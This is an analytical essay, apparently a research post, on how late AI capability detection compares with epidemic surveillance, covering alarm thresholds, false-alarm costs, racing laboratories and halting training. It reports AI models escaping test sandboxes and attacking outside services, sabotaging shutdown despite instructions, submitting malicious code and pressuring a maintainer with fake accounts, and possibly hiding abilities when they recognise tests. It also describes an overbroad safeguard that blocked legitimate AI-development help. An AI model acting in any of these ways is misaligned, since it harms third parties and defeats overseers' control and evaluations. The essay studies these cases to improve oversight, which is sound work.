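Surveys need to be paired with a second signal because it is so uncertain how much a productivity gain speeds up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making research labour four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, although it considers such a large gain very unlikely. Anthropic, whose survey found a roughly fourfold gain, thinks the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the pace of progress. If progress rises as a power of productivity, Anthropic's view implies that a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times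 as fast. The two define productivity somewhat differently, but the same survey answer could evidently be either alarming or fairly unimportant.

The best way to combine the signals depends on the response they would trigger. Suppose two independent signals each have a 30% chance of missing a real speed-up and a 10% chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who acts when either signal appears misses only 9% of speed-ups but has a 19% chance of a false alarm. An evaluator who waits for both has a 1% chance of a false alarm but misses 51% of speed-ups. A sensible plan would start an investigation on either signal and require both for a burdensome restriction. Waiting for agreement also takes time, as Britain's modellers found when they held back a fatality estimate for almost three weeks.

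Companies would collect most of this information themselves, and they might understate automation to avoid regulation. Outsiders can check some of it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, for example, Anthropic gave it unpublished results from monitoring for signs of faster AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP generally favours public disclosure so that more researchers can study the trends. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, perhaps with governments publishing only industry totals. Confidential reporting seems more realistic for computing records, because publishing them would show rivals what a company is working on.

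### Routes nobody expected

In February 2020, American testing targeted travellers and so missed local spread. Assessments of AI can rest on similar assumptions about where a danger will come from. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview relied mainly on its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic did consider that a model might greatly speed up progress through a few narrow skills, but thought this unlikely and expected staff to notice if it happened. That may be too confident, because a narrow skill such as choosing experiments that need less computing could ease one of the main constraints on AI research without replacing anyone.

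Changing a model's scaffold, the set of tools it works with, can also reveal an ability that the standard test misses. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a program that runs on an AI chip. The company equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, just short of the eight-hour mark, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, far beyond the 40-hour mark.

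Letting outsiders test a model as they see fit is the counterpart of sequencing everything in a sample. Anthropic gave several partners an early version of Mythos Preview on those terms. One test used an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. Because the test had a time limit and used an early version of Mythos Preview, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Like broad sequencing, open-ended testing has the drawback that someone has to interpret each result. It should supplement standard tests, which make models easier to compare.

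### Agreeing the response first

Agreeing on a response in advance can shorten the response delay, though not remove it. Britain had no plan for a lockdown in March 2020 and lost days deciding on one. In the foot-and-mouth epidemic, a firm deadline made culling faster, although the average time still exceeded the deadline. For AI, if an agreement cut the total delay from eight months to six, the alarm level could rise from 25% to 35% of the dangerous level at a doubling time of four months, and the evaluator would have fewer needless alarms.

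OpenAI's safety framework includes such an agreement. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) explains that when a model reaches the framework's Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. That month, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Experts disagreed with OpenAI about whether the models had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and outsiders had no clear way to tell whether the promised halt was due.

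The Critical level for self-improvement has a similar problem. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that one way of reaching it requires progress to become five times as fast for "several months", without specifying how many months or how to measure progress. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, a fivefold speed-up would mean a doubling every six weeks. If confirming the speed-up took three months, the time horizon would grow more than fourfold in that time. An agreement therefore has to specify the measurement and the alarm level, and preferably name an independent body to do the measuring.

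IFP proposes "if-then" agreements. Policymakers would specify which automated research activities carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. If AI research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and chips from those activities to safety research, or to putting existing AI to wider use. Companies would lose less this way than by leaving a laboratory idle, so the response would be easier to trigger early. The proposal leaves open where to set the thresholds, which determine how often the response is needed.

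### What a false alarm costs

An alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level will sometimes be false. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When the company followed up, the contributions appeared real but smaller than first reported, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Pausing after each report would have been expensive.

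Safeguards use resources even when development continues. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring increases the computing needed during development by 20%. Computing power for training has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a 20% increase equals about six weeks of growth. Keeping advanced training paused also delays new products.

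Safeguards also burden users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to one that made Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company revised this safeguard two days after the launch to send such requests to an Opus model instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions also went to a weaker model. The inconvenience to one biologist may be small, but it recurs with every harmless question the biology safeguard catches.

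A simple calculation shows when acting is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that an alarm is correct, F the cost of a needless response, and H the extra harm if a real problem doubles before anyone acts. Suppose that waiting for one doubling time would settle the question. Acting now wastes F if the alarm is false, and waiting costs H if it is real, so acting now is better when:

p > F/(F + H)

Suppose that H, the loss from waiting if the problem is real, is 100. Extra testing that causes a loss of 1 is worth doing if the chance of a real problem is above 1%. A safeguard that causes a loss of 10 is worthwhile above 9%, and a pause that causes a loss of 50 is worthwhile above 33%. If settling the question would take two doublings instead of one, and harm is proportional to capability, H rises to 300 and the pause is worthwhile above 14%.

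These values are invented, and nobody has good figures for either F or H. The calculation still shows why a response that does little harm if it proves unnecessary should have a lower alarm level than a pause. It also shows that a false alarm can be worse than a missed doubling when H is small. H is small if the capability is still far below the dangerous level, because one doubling uses up some of the safety margin but does little harm. It is also small if AI adds little to later research, because a missed capability then does not compound. Repeated false alarms also do harm by making people less likely to respond to real ones.

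F also depends on what competitors do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." For a government that believes this, a needless pause does far more harm than the loss of a few months of progress. But this argument is strongest against a long halt by one country, and weaker against extra tests or a safeguard that barely slows development.

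### Why competing laboratories wait too long

Competition pushes the alarm level up, although the delay formula requires it to be low. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines two competing laboratories, each with a private warning system. Each must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because they fear falling behind, the laboratories set their risk thresholds too high to prompt action. Even a compelling warning then does not lead them to act together. In the model, this is a hysteresis trap, a state that persists after the conditions have changed.

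Sharing the evidence may not solve the problem. A laboratory would benefit if its rival slowed down, so the rival may suspect that a warning exaggerates the danger. A laboratory that shares only its most alarming results can damage trust in all the evidence it shares later. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI laboratories. Restraint by one laboratory does not slow the race, because the others gain as much from speed as before. A common rule limiting the share of resources they devote to research does slow it. The takeoff period, when AI capability rises very quickly, lasts 18 months without the rule and 69 months with it. An eight-month delay in detection and response would take up 44% of the shorter period but only 12% of the longer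 one. These times come from an illustrative calibration, so the contrast between them matters more than the exact figures.

Laboratories also need to detect when a rival has stopped, and this delay is separate from the time it takes to notice a dangerous capability. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that would each prefer to stop once the risk is high enough, provided the other also stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. If detection is too slow, both may continue until disaster. If detection is faster but still delayed, they do stop, and their average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

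In their model, faster monitoring is not always an improvement. When firms have only moderate trust in each other's rationality, faster monitoring can lead each to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping early becomes stable again only when monitoring is fast enough. *Information Hazards in AI Races* likewise finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Laboratories may race harder if they learn they are close in capability, while a laboratory that learns it is far behind may give up.

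*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a limited disaster will not slow a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by prompting new liability rules. That prediction depends heavily on the size of the prize, because a laboratory loses less by heeding a warning if second place is still profitable.

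These models strengthen the case for outside verification. IFP recommends that the US government and industry develop ways to check how others use AI chips, build a data centre where outsiders can verify the work, and prepare guidelines with China on rapid capability growth. Verification technology would take time to develop, so governments would have to start well before an alarm. Until it exists, a laboratory with a genuine warning has to persuade rivals who have good reason to doubt the warning.

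## Where does the comparison with epidemics break down?

The math of epidemic growth can be used to set an alarm level for AI only if AI capabilities and epidemics grow alike in the ways that affect timing. People have compared AI with COVID-19 since the first months of the pandemic, but mostly to argue about how governments and the public react to warnings. They have rarely discussed whether a test might miss a capability.

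### What people have used the comparison for

Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, considered a future in which AI transforms the world gradually enough that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Governments would then have time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna argued that they had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. As late as March 2020, many people dismissed the virus as just like the flu.

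Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised three objections in the comments on the post. One was that the pandemic created new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour would probably stay much the same as systems grew more powerful. Another commenter replied that governments had also failed at well-understood problems, and Shah agreed that this weakened the objection.

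Shah also argued that AI developers could learn from failures in weak systems and so prevent failures in powerful ones. The equivalent for a pandemic would be preventing it. Krakovna replied that this is partly possible, for example through better laboratory safety and less contact with wild animals. Another commenter doubted that every problem would show up in weak systems first.

The remaining objection is that institutions may have more time to respond to AI. Shah noted that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was probably too slow for the pandemic but would be more than fast enough if the decisions about AI could take years. Two months is 15 doublings for an outbreak that doubles every four days, but half a doubling for a time horizon that doubles every four months. However, the outbreak in China was already public knowledge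 when the two months began, so they leave out much of the detection delay. Shah also pointed out that AI may never produce an obvious crisis of the kind that speeds up decisions.

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the AI systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, wrote a blog post likening talk of an AI bubble to early reactions to COVID-19. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* quotes him as saying that commentators had treated the pandemic as "a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon" long after its scale was obvious from the trend. As defined here, detection delay includes the time people take to recognise a trend in published data. But Schrittwieser's argument assumes that someone has measured the trend, and in Seattle in February 2020 the official case counts contained no trend to extrapolate.

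Exponential growth does not last indefinitely, as critics of such comparisons point out. *AI Is Not Covid* (Coogan, February 2026) notes that COVID-19 did not keep growing exponentially either, and *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) compares some readings of METR's chart to expecting a baby to keep doubling in weight. But an evaluator allowing for an eight-month delay needs the trend to last only another eight months.

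Coogan was replying to the most widely read version of the comparison. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to recall February 2020 and wrote that AI was in its own "this seems overblown" phase. Shumer, who runs an AI company, worried that people who had tried only old or free models would not prepare for the effect on their jobs. He advised them to use the best models every day and build up savings. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, agreed that AI could do complex work at record speed. But they objected to evoking the fear of a pandemic, because they thought it would make people defensive and push legislators towards restrictions.

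Better testing would not settle this dispute, because it is about public reaction and both sides largely accept what the models can do. But Chilson and Frazier's worry is relevant to the harm false alarms cause. If a warning about AI makes people avoid a useful tool, the harm goes beyond delaying a company's products.

### Capability has no natural unit

Epidemiologists often miss infections, but they know that infections are what they are trying to count. Two hundred infections are twice as many as a hundred and, if the patients are similar, do about twice the harm. AI capability has no comparable unit, so whether it is growing exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it.

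METR's time horizon illustrates the problem. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours. That step added more hours than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with 12 or more between GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that could manage tasks of a few seconds at most, and Opus 4.5. Counting doublings seems more sensible than counting hours, but it isn't the only alternative. The share of METR's tasks that models complete rose in roughly a straight line up to 2024 and in a steeper straight line after that, rather than exponentially.

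The choice of scale does not affect when the alarm should sound. Suppose a time horizon of 40 hours is dangerous, time horizons double every four months, and each doubling comes with a rise of 6 percentage points in the share of tasks completed, roughly as on METR's older task set.

| Time | Time horizon | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months before the dangerous level | 10 hours | 68% |
| 4 months before | 20 hours | 74% |
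| At the dangerous level | 40 hours | 80% |
| 8 months after | 160 hours | 92% |

An evaluator who needs eight months of warning can set the threshold at 10 hours or at 68% of tasks, and models will reach both on the same day. Any other scale that ranks the models in the same order would also work, as long as the evaluator knows how fast models are advancing on it.

The harm from a late alarm is harder to estimate for AI than for an outbreak. The number of infections is a fair guide to an outbreak's harm, but nobody knows whether harm from AI follows the time horizon, the share of tasks or something else. If safeguards come eight months late, capability is four times the dangerous level when measured by time horizon, but 15% above it when measured by share of tasks. METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI system needs human help half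 as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes people longer to fix. That suggests late detection does less harm than a fourfold rise in the time horizon implies. But harm could also rise faster than the time horizon, for example if a model is of little use to an attacker until it can complete an entire attack alone. The lack of an agreed measure therefore makes the harm from delay more uncertain, but not clearly greater or smaller.

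This problem is less severe for research automation than for capability in general. Burtsev's model measures capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks, and money has a natural zero and meaningful ratios. If the cost halves, a company can do twice as many of those tasks for the same budget. Someone still has to choose the tasks, though, and a set that omits the hardest parts of research would make automation look more complete than it is.

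METR's results in other fields show how much the choice of tasks matters. Time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress at a doubling time of four months. One AI system can therefore be well past an alarm level in one field and years away from it in another. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether hours are a sensible measure of difficulty at all, since digging a canal by hand, changing a politician's mind and discovering the laws of electromagnetism are hard in different ways.

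### When the harm begins

Unlike a virus, which spreads and does harm without anyone deciding to use it, an AI capability does harm only when someone uses the system. A model that could automate research but sits unused on a server hurts nobody and does not help build its successor. Late detection of a capability is therefore less harmful than late detection of an outbreak, as long as the developer keeps the model idle. A developer can also test a model before using it, whereas health workers can study a new virus only after it has infected someone.

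Developers rarely hold a new model back from internal use for long. Anthropic's staff were already using Claude Mythos Preview for their own research while METR was testing it. A research capability would compound through this kind of internal use, which can begin months before the public has heard of the model.

Careful internal use can also help detection. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and developed new tests based on what it had learned. The closest parallel in epidemiology is a doctor noticing a strange illness in the first few patients. Limiting use kept the possible harm small, but some harm had to occur before the tests could improve.

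Exposure to AI can grow in sudden steps. Suppose 1,000 employees use a model for three months before the company releases it to a million people. The number of users rises a thousandfold in a day. An outbreak that doubles every 4 days would take about 40 days to grow that much. Finding a dangerous ability the day before release would then be far more valuable than finding it the day after, while finding it a day earlier in the middle of the three months may make little difference. In an outbreak, the harm from a day's delay has no such jump. For abilities that outsiders could misuse, evaluators would do better to schedule their most thorough tests before each release than at fixed intervals.

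For research automation, the relevant step comes before public release, when the developer's own staff start to rely on the model. A thorough test just before release could therefore be too late.

The effects of AI are also unevenly spread. Coogan contrasts the pandemic, when anyone could fall ill, with coding tools, which may change a programmer's work completely while surgeons still operate by hand. He concludes that people far from the software industry have little need to rush. Their experience is also a poor guide to how fast AI is improving inside AI companies. An unchecked epidemic eventually fills hospital beds in every town, but research automation could advance far inside a few companies before it changed much outside them, so the public would recognise it later.

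### What a developer can examine and outsiders can't

A developer can run the same AI model a thousand times, give it different tools, and keep a copy to test again next year. Epidemiologists can't go back to an earlier point in an outbreak and collect more samples. The Seattle Flu Study could partly reconstruct the weeks around 1 February 2020 only because it had collected swabs at the time.

A developer that stores its earlier models could measure its own detection delay. If a new test reveals an ability in the current model, the developer can run that test on every earlier version to find out when the ability first appeared. Dating the start of an outbreak takes genomes and simulations, and researchers still disagree by weeks about when the Bundibugyo epidemic began. A developer could have its answer within days, see how late its older tests were, and correct its mistakes more easily than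 a health agency can.

Outsiders have no such access and depend on what the developer discloses, so any delay in disclosure adds to the delay in detection. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI held back news of an incident it later described as misalignment similar to the attack on Hugging Face. The company said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, evaluation or deployment, and it promised to change its approach.

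Judged by growth alone, a three-week delay in assessing AI does little damage. With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon grows about 13% in three weeks, while an outbreak that doubles every four days grows 38-fold. The more serious problem is that outsiders may never learn of some findings. Evidence of an outbreak reaches many independent observers, such as doctors, laboratories and airports abroad, and Wuhan's doctors noticed the first cluster without a special surveillance system. The company that owns an unreleased model holds most of the evidence about it. For outsiders, the absence of reported problems can therefore be as uninformative as the absence of confirmed cases was in Seattle, where almost nobody without a travel history had been tested.

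### Stopping a training run

A company that finds a problem with an AI system can stop training it the same day, but no government can stop an epidemic that quickly. People in England went on catching and dying of COVID-19 for months after the lockdown began.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an AI agent that was practising search tasks in the run and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. On 20 September the agent found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and it reached a public chatbot through that gap. In its safety case, the company's argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the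 live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI kept the pause in place until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

Changes to the safeguards followed. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a leading model. In October, Campbell (2026) reported the next step in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The safeguards OpenAI described in November include an automatic stop if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. A separate system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

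Those 35 seconds matter most when a model is already doing harm, such as by attacking a website, because the damage can increase by the minute. They matter much less for a research capability that doubles every few months, because nearly all the delay comes before the order, while evaluators wait for the next test, analyse the results and decide whether to believe them. A monitor can detect a forbidden internet connection automatically, but there is no equally simple signal that a model has begun to speed up research dangerously.

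A halt can still prevent much of the growth that would occur during the response. In the earlier example, the total delay was eight months, three of which were spent building safeguards. If the company stops development as soon as it recognises the problem, capability grows for only the first five months. With a doubling time of four months, the alarm level can then be 42% of the dangerous level instead of 25%. The company would have fewer false alarms, although each one would be more disruptive because it would stop development.

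The halt also has to work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that a kill switch failed. In a 2025 experiment by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Viruses evolve resistance to drugs, but they do not interfere with the systems that supply them. Because a model might sabotage its own shutdown, a stop that depends on its cooperation is less reliable than one that cuts off its output from outside.

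Stopping the growth of AI capability also does not reverse it. When an epidemic shrinks, most of the infected recover and infections can fall back below the level that caused the alarm, but a model stays as capable as before when its company pauses development. The company can delete the model, but its researchers still know how they built it. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* compares this to the failure to eradicate COVID-19, and predicts that highly general AI, once built, would not go away even after millions of deaths. That prediction is speculative, but it seems right that a late alarm leaves safeguards further behind, and that the gap does not close by itself.

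### Rivals and copies

One company's halt applies only to that company. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its own safeguards good enough to prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases without stopping altogether.

How much time a company gains by pausing alone depends on its lead. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The rival reaches the leader's level after two months and continues past it. The pause therefore sets back the most capable model in the world by at most two months, however long the leader waits. The delay would be longer only if the rival relied on the leader's published ideas. A country that locks down alone also leaves the epidemic growing elsewhere,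 but it protects its own residents as long as the measures last and it can keep infected travellers out. A company that pauses alone does not protect its staff and customers from another company's model.

In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company describes its pause as costly and argues for common rules because a laboratory that holds back by itself can lose ground. Under its proposal, every laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going beyond an agreed level of capability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify the capability threshold or what would count as passing, so it can't yet shorten anyone's response. Even a clear rule would depend on laboratories believing each other's warnings, which competition makes difficult.

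A model with a missed capability can be impossible to recall once it has been copied. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or someone steals them, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model even if the company is ordered to halt. A copied model is like an infection outside a quarantined town, except that copying has no generation time, so thousands of people can download the same file on the same day.

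A virus uses its host's cells, but a large model needs expensive hardware, and each copy is no more capable than the original. Both facts limit the harm from copying, although many copies can together do more research if their owners have the computing power. Copying therefore adds most to the harm from late detection when the computing needed is cheap. In every case, it makes the last test before a company publishes its weights especially important, because the company can correct a false negative later if it has kept the weights private and secure, but can only warn people once it has published them.

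### How much practice do evaluators get?

Epidemics recur, and each one provides data for the next. Liu and colleagues could check their surveillance model against the dates when American states found their first cases of COVID-19. Evaluators of AI have many models to test, but they have not yet seen a company clearly enter the self-amplifying regime, so they cannot know how early their warnings would come.

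Confidence in a test builds slowly, by the same calculation that gives what a run of negative swabs can rule out. A test that has detected 5 out of 5 dangerous capabilities could still miss up to 45% of cases, and one that has detected 50 out of 50 could still miss up to 6%. These limits assume that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if each generation of models has new abilities.

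Forecasts have the same weakness. METR noted in January that a timelines model from the AI Futures Project was highly sensitive to how much faster each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Varying that one parameter moved the predicted arrival of an AI system that could automate coding from 2028 to 2050. There was little data for choosing the parameter's value, whereas an epidemiologist estimating the generation time of a new coronavirus could at least start from data on SARS.

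Governments can have precedents and still fail to use them. Krakovna argued that countries had learned some useful lessons from SARS but had not applied them well to COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Krakovna later added that Britain, for political reasons, had been slow to lock down against the Alpha variant, even though officials knew by then how much timing mattered. Responses to the Omicron variant were generally faster than those to the original virus, which gave Krakovna some hope that institutions improve with practice. If so, minor AI incidents may prepare governments for serious ones, provided that the serious ones are similar.

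Evaluators can partly make up for their lack of experience by rehearsing. A developer could train a model to have a known ability, hide that ability from the evaluators, and see whether they find it, whereas epidemiologists cannot release a virus to test their surveillance. Rehearsals would help with false negatives in particular tests, but they would reveal little about whether AI progress as a whole will accelerate. The shortage of precedents makes long delays more likely and harder to notice, though it does not make each month of delay more harmful. Evaluators therefore need a larger margin between the alarm level and the dangerous level.

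### Tests that a model may recognise

A virus behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing for it, even if it has evolved or been designed to escape a particular test. An AI model that recognises a test could behave differently during it, and Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models can often tell when they are being evaluated.

Suppose a model recognises a test in 90% of runs and hides a dangerous behaviour whenever it does, so that only one run in ten can reveal the behaviour. A thousand clean runs would normally rule out a rate above 0.3%, but here they rule out only a rate above 3%. If the model recognises the test in every run, repeating it won't help, as with the Ebola test in Bunia. This kind of false negative can last through many rounds of testing, which would make late detection much more harmful than the interval between tests suggests.

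It is less clear how often this happens. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During a cybersecurity test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test. The newer models may therefore behave better, or they may only be better at spotting tests.

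Another result from the replays suggests that recognition does not fully explain a model's behaviour. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. If it had attacked only because it believed the scenario was fictional, this information should have reduced the attacks, unless the model did not believe it.

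These results also concern what a model chooses to do, whereas a capability evaluation measures what it is able to do. A model would have to underperform deliberately to mislead the evaluator, and recognising a test does not show that it is doing so. But unlike a health agency testing sewage, a developer who relies on evaluations to rule out a research capability has to consider that the model may be deliberately underperforming.

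More realistic tests are harder to recognise as tests, but they can do more damage. The institute ran the July test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, which is how the malicious code reached a real project. The institute says no harm resulted.
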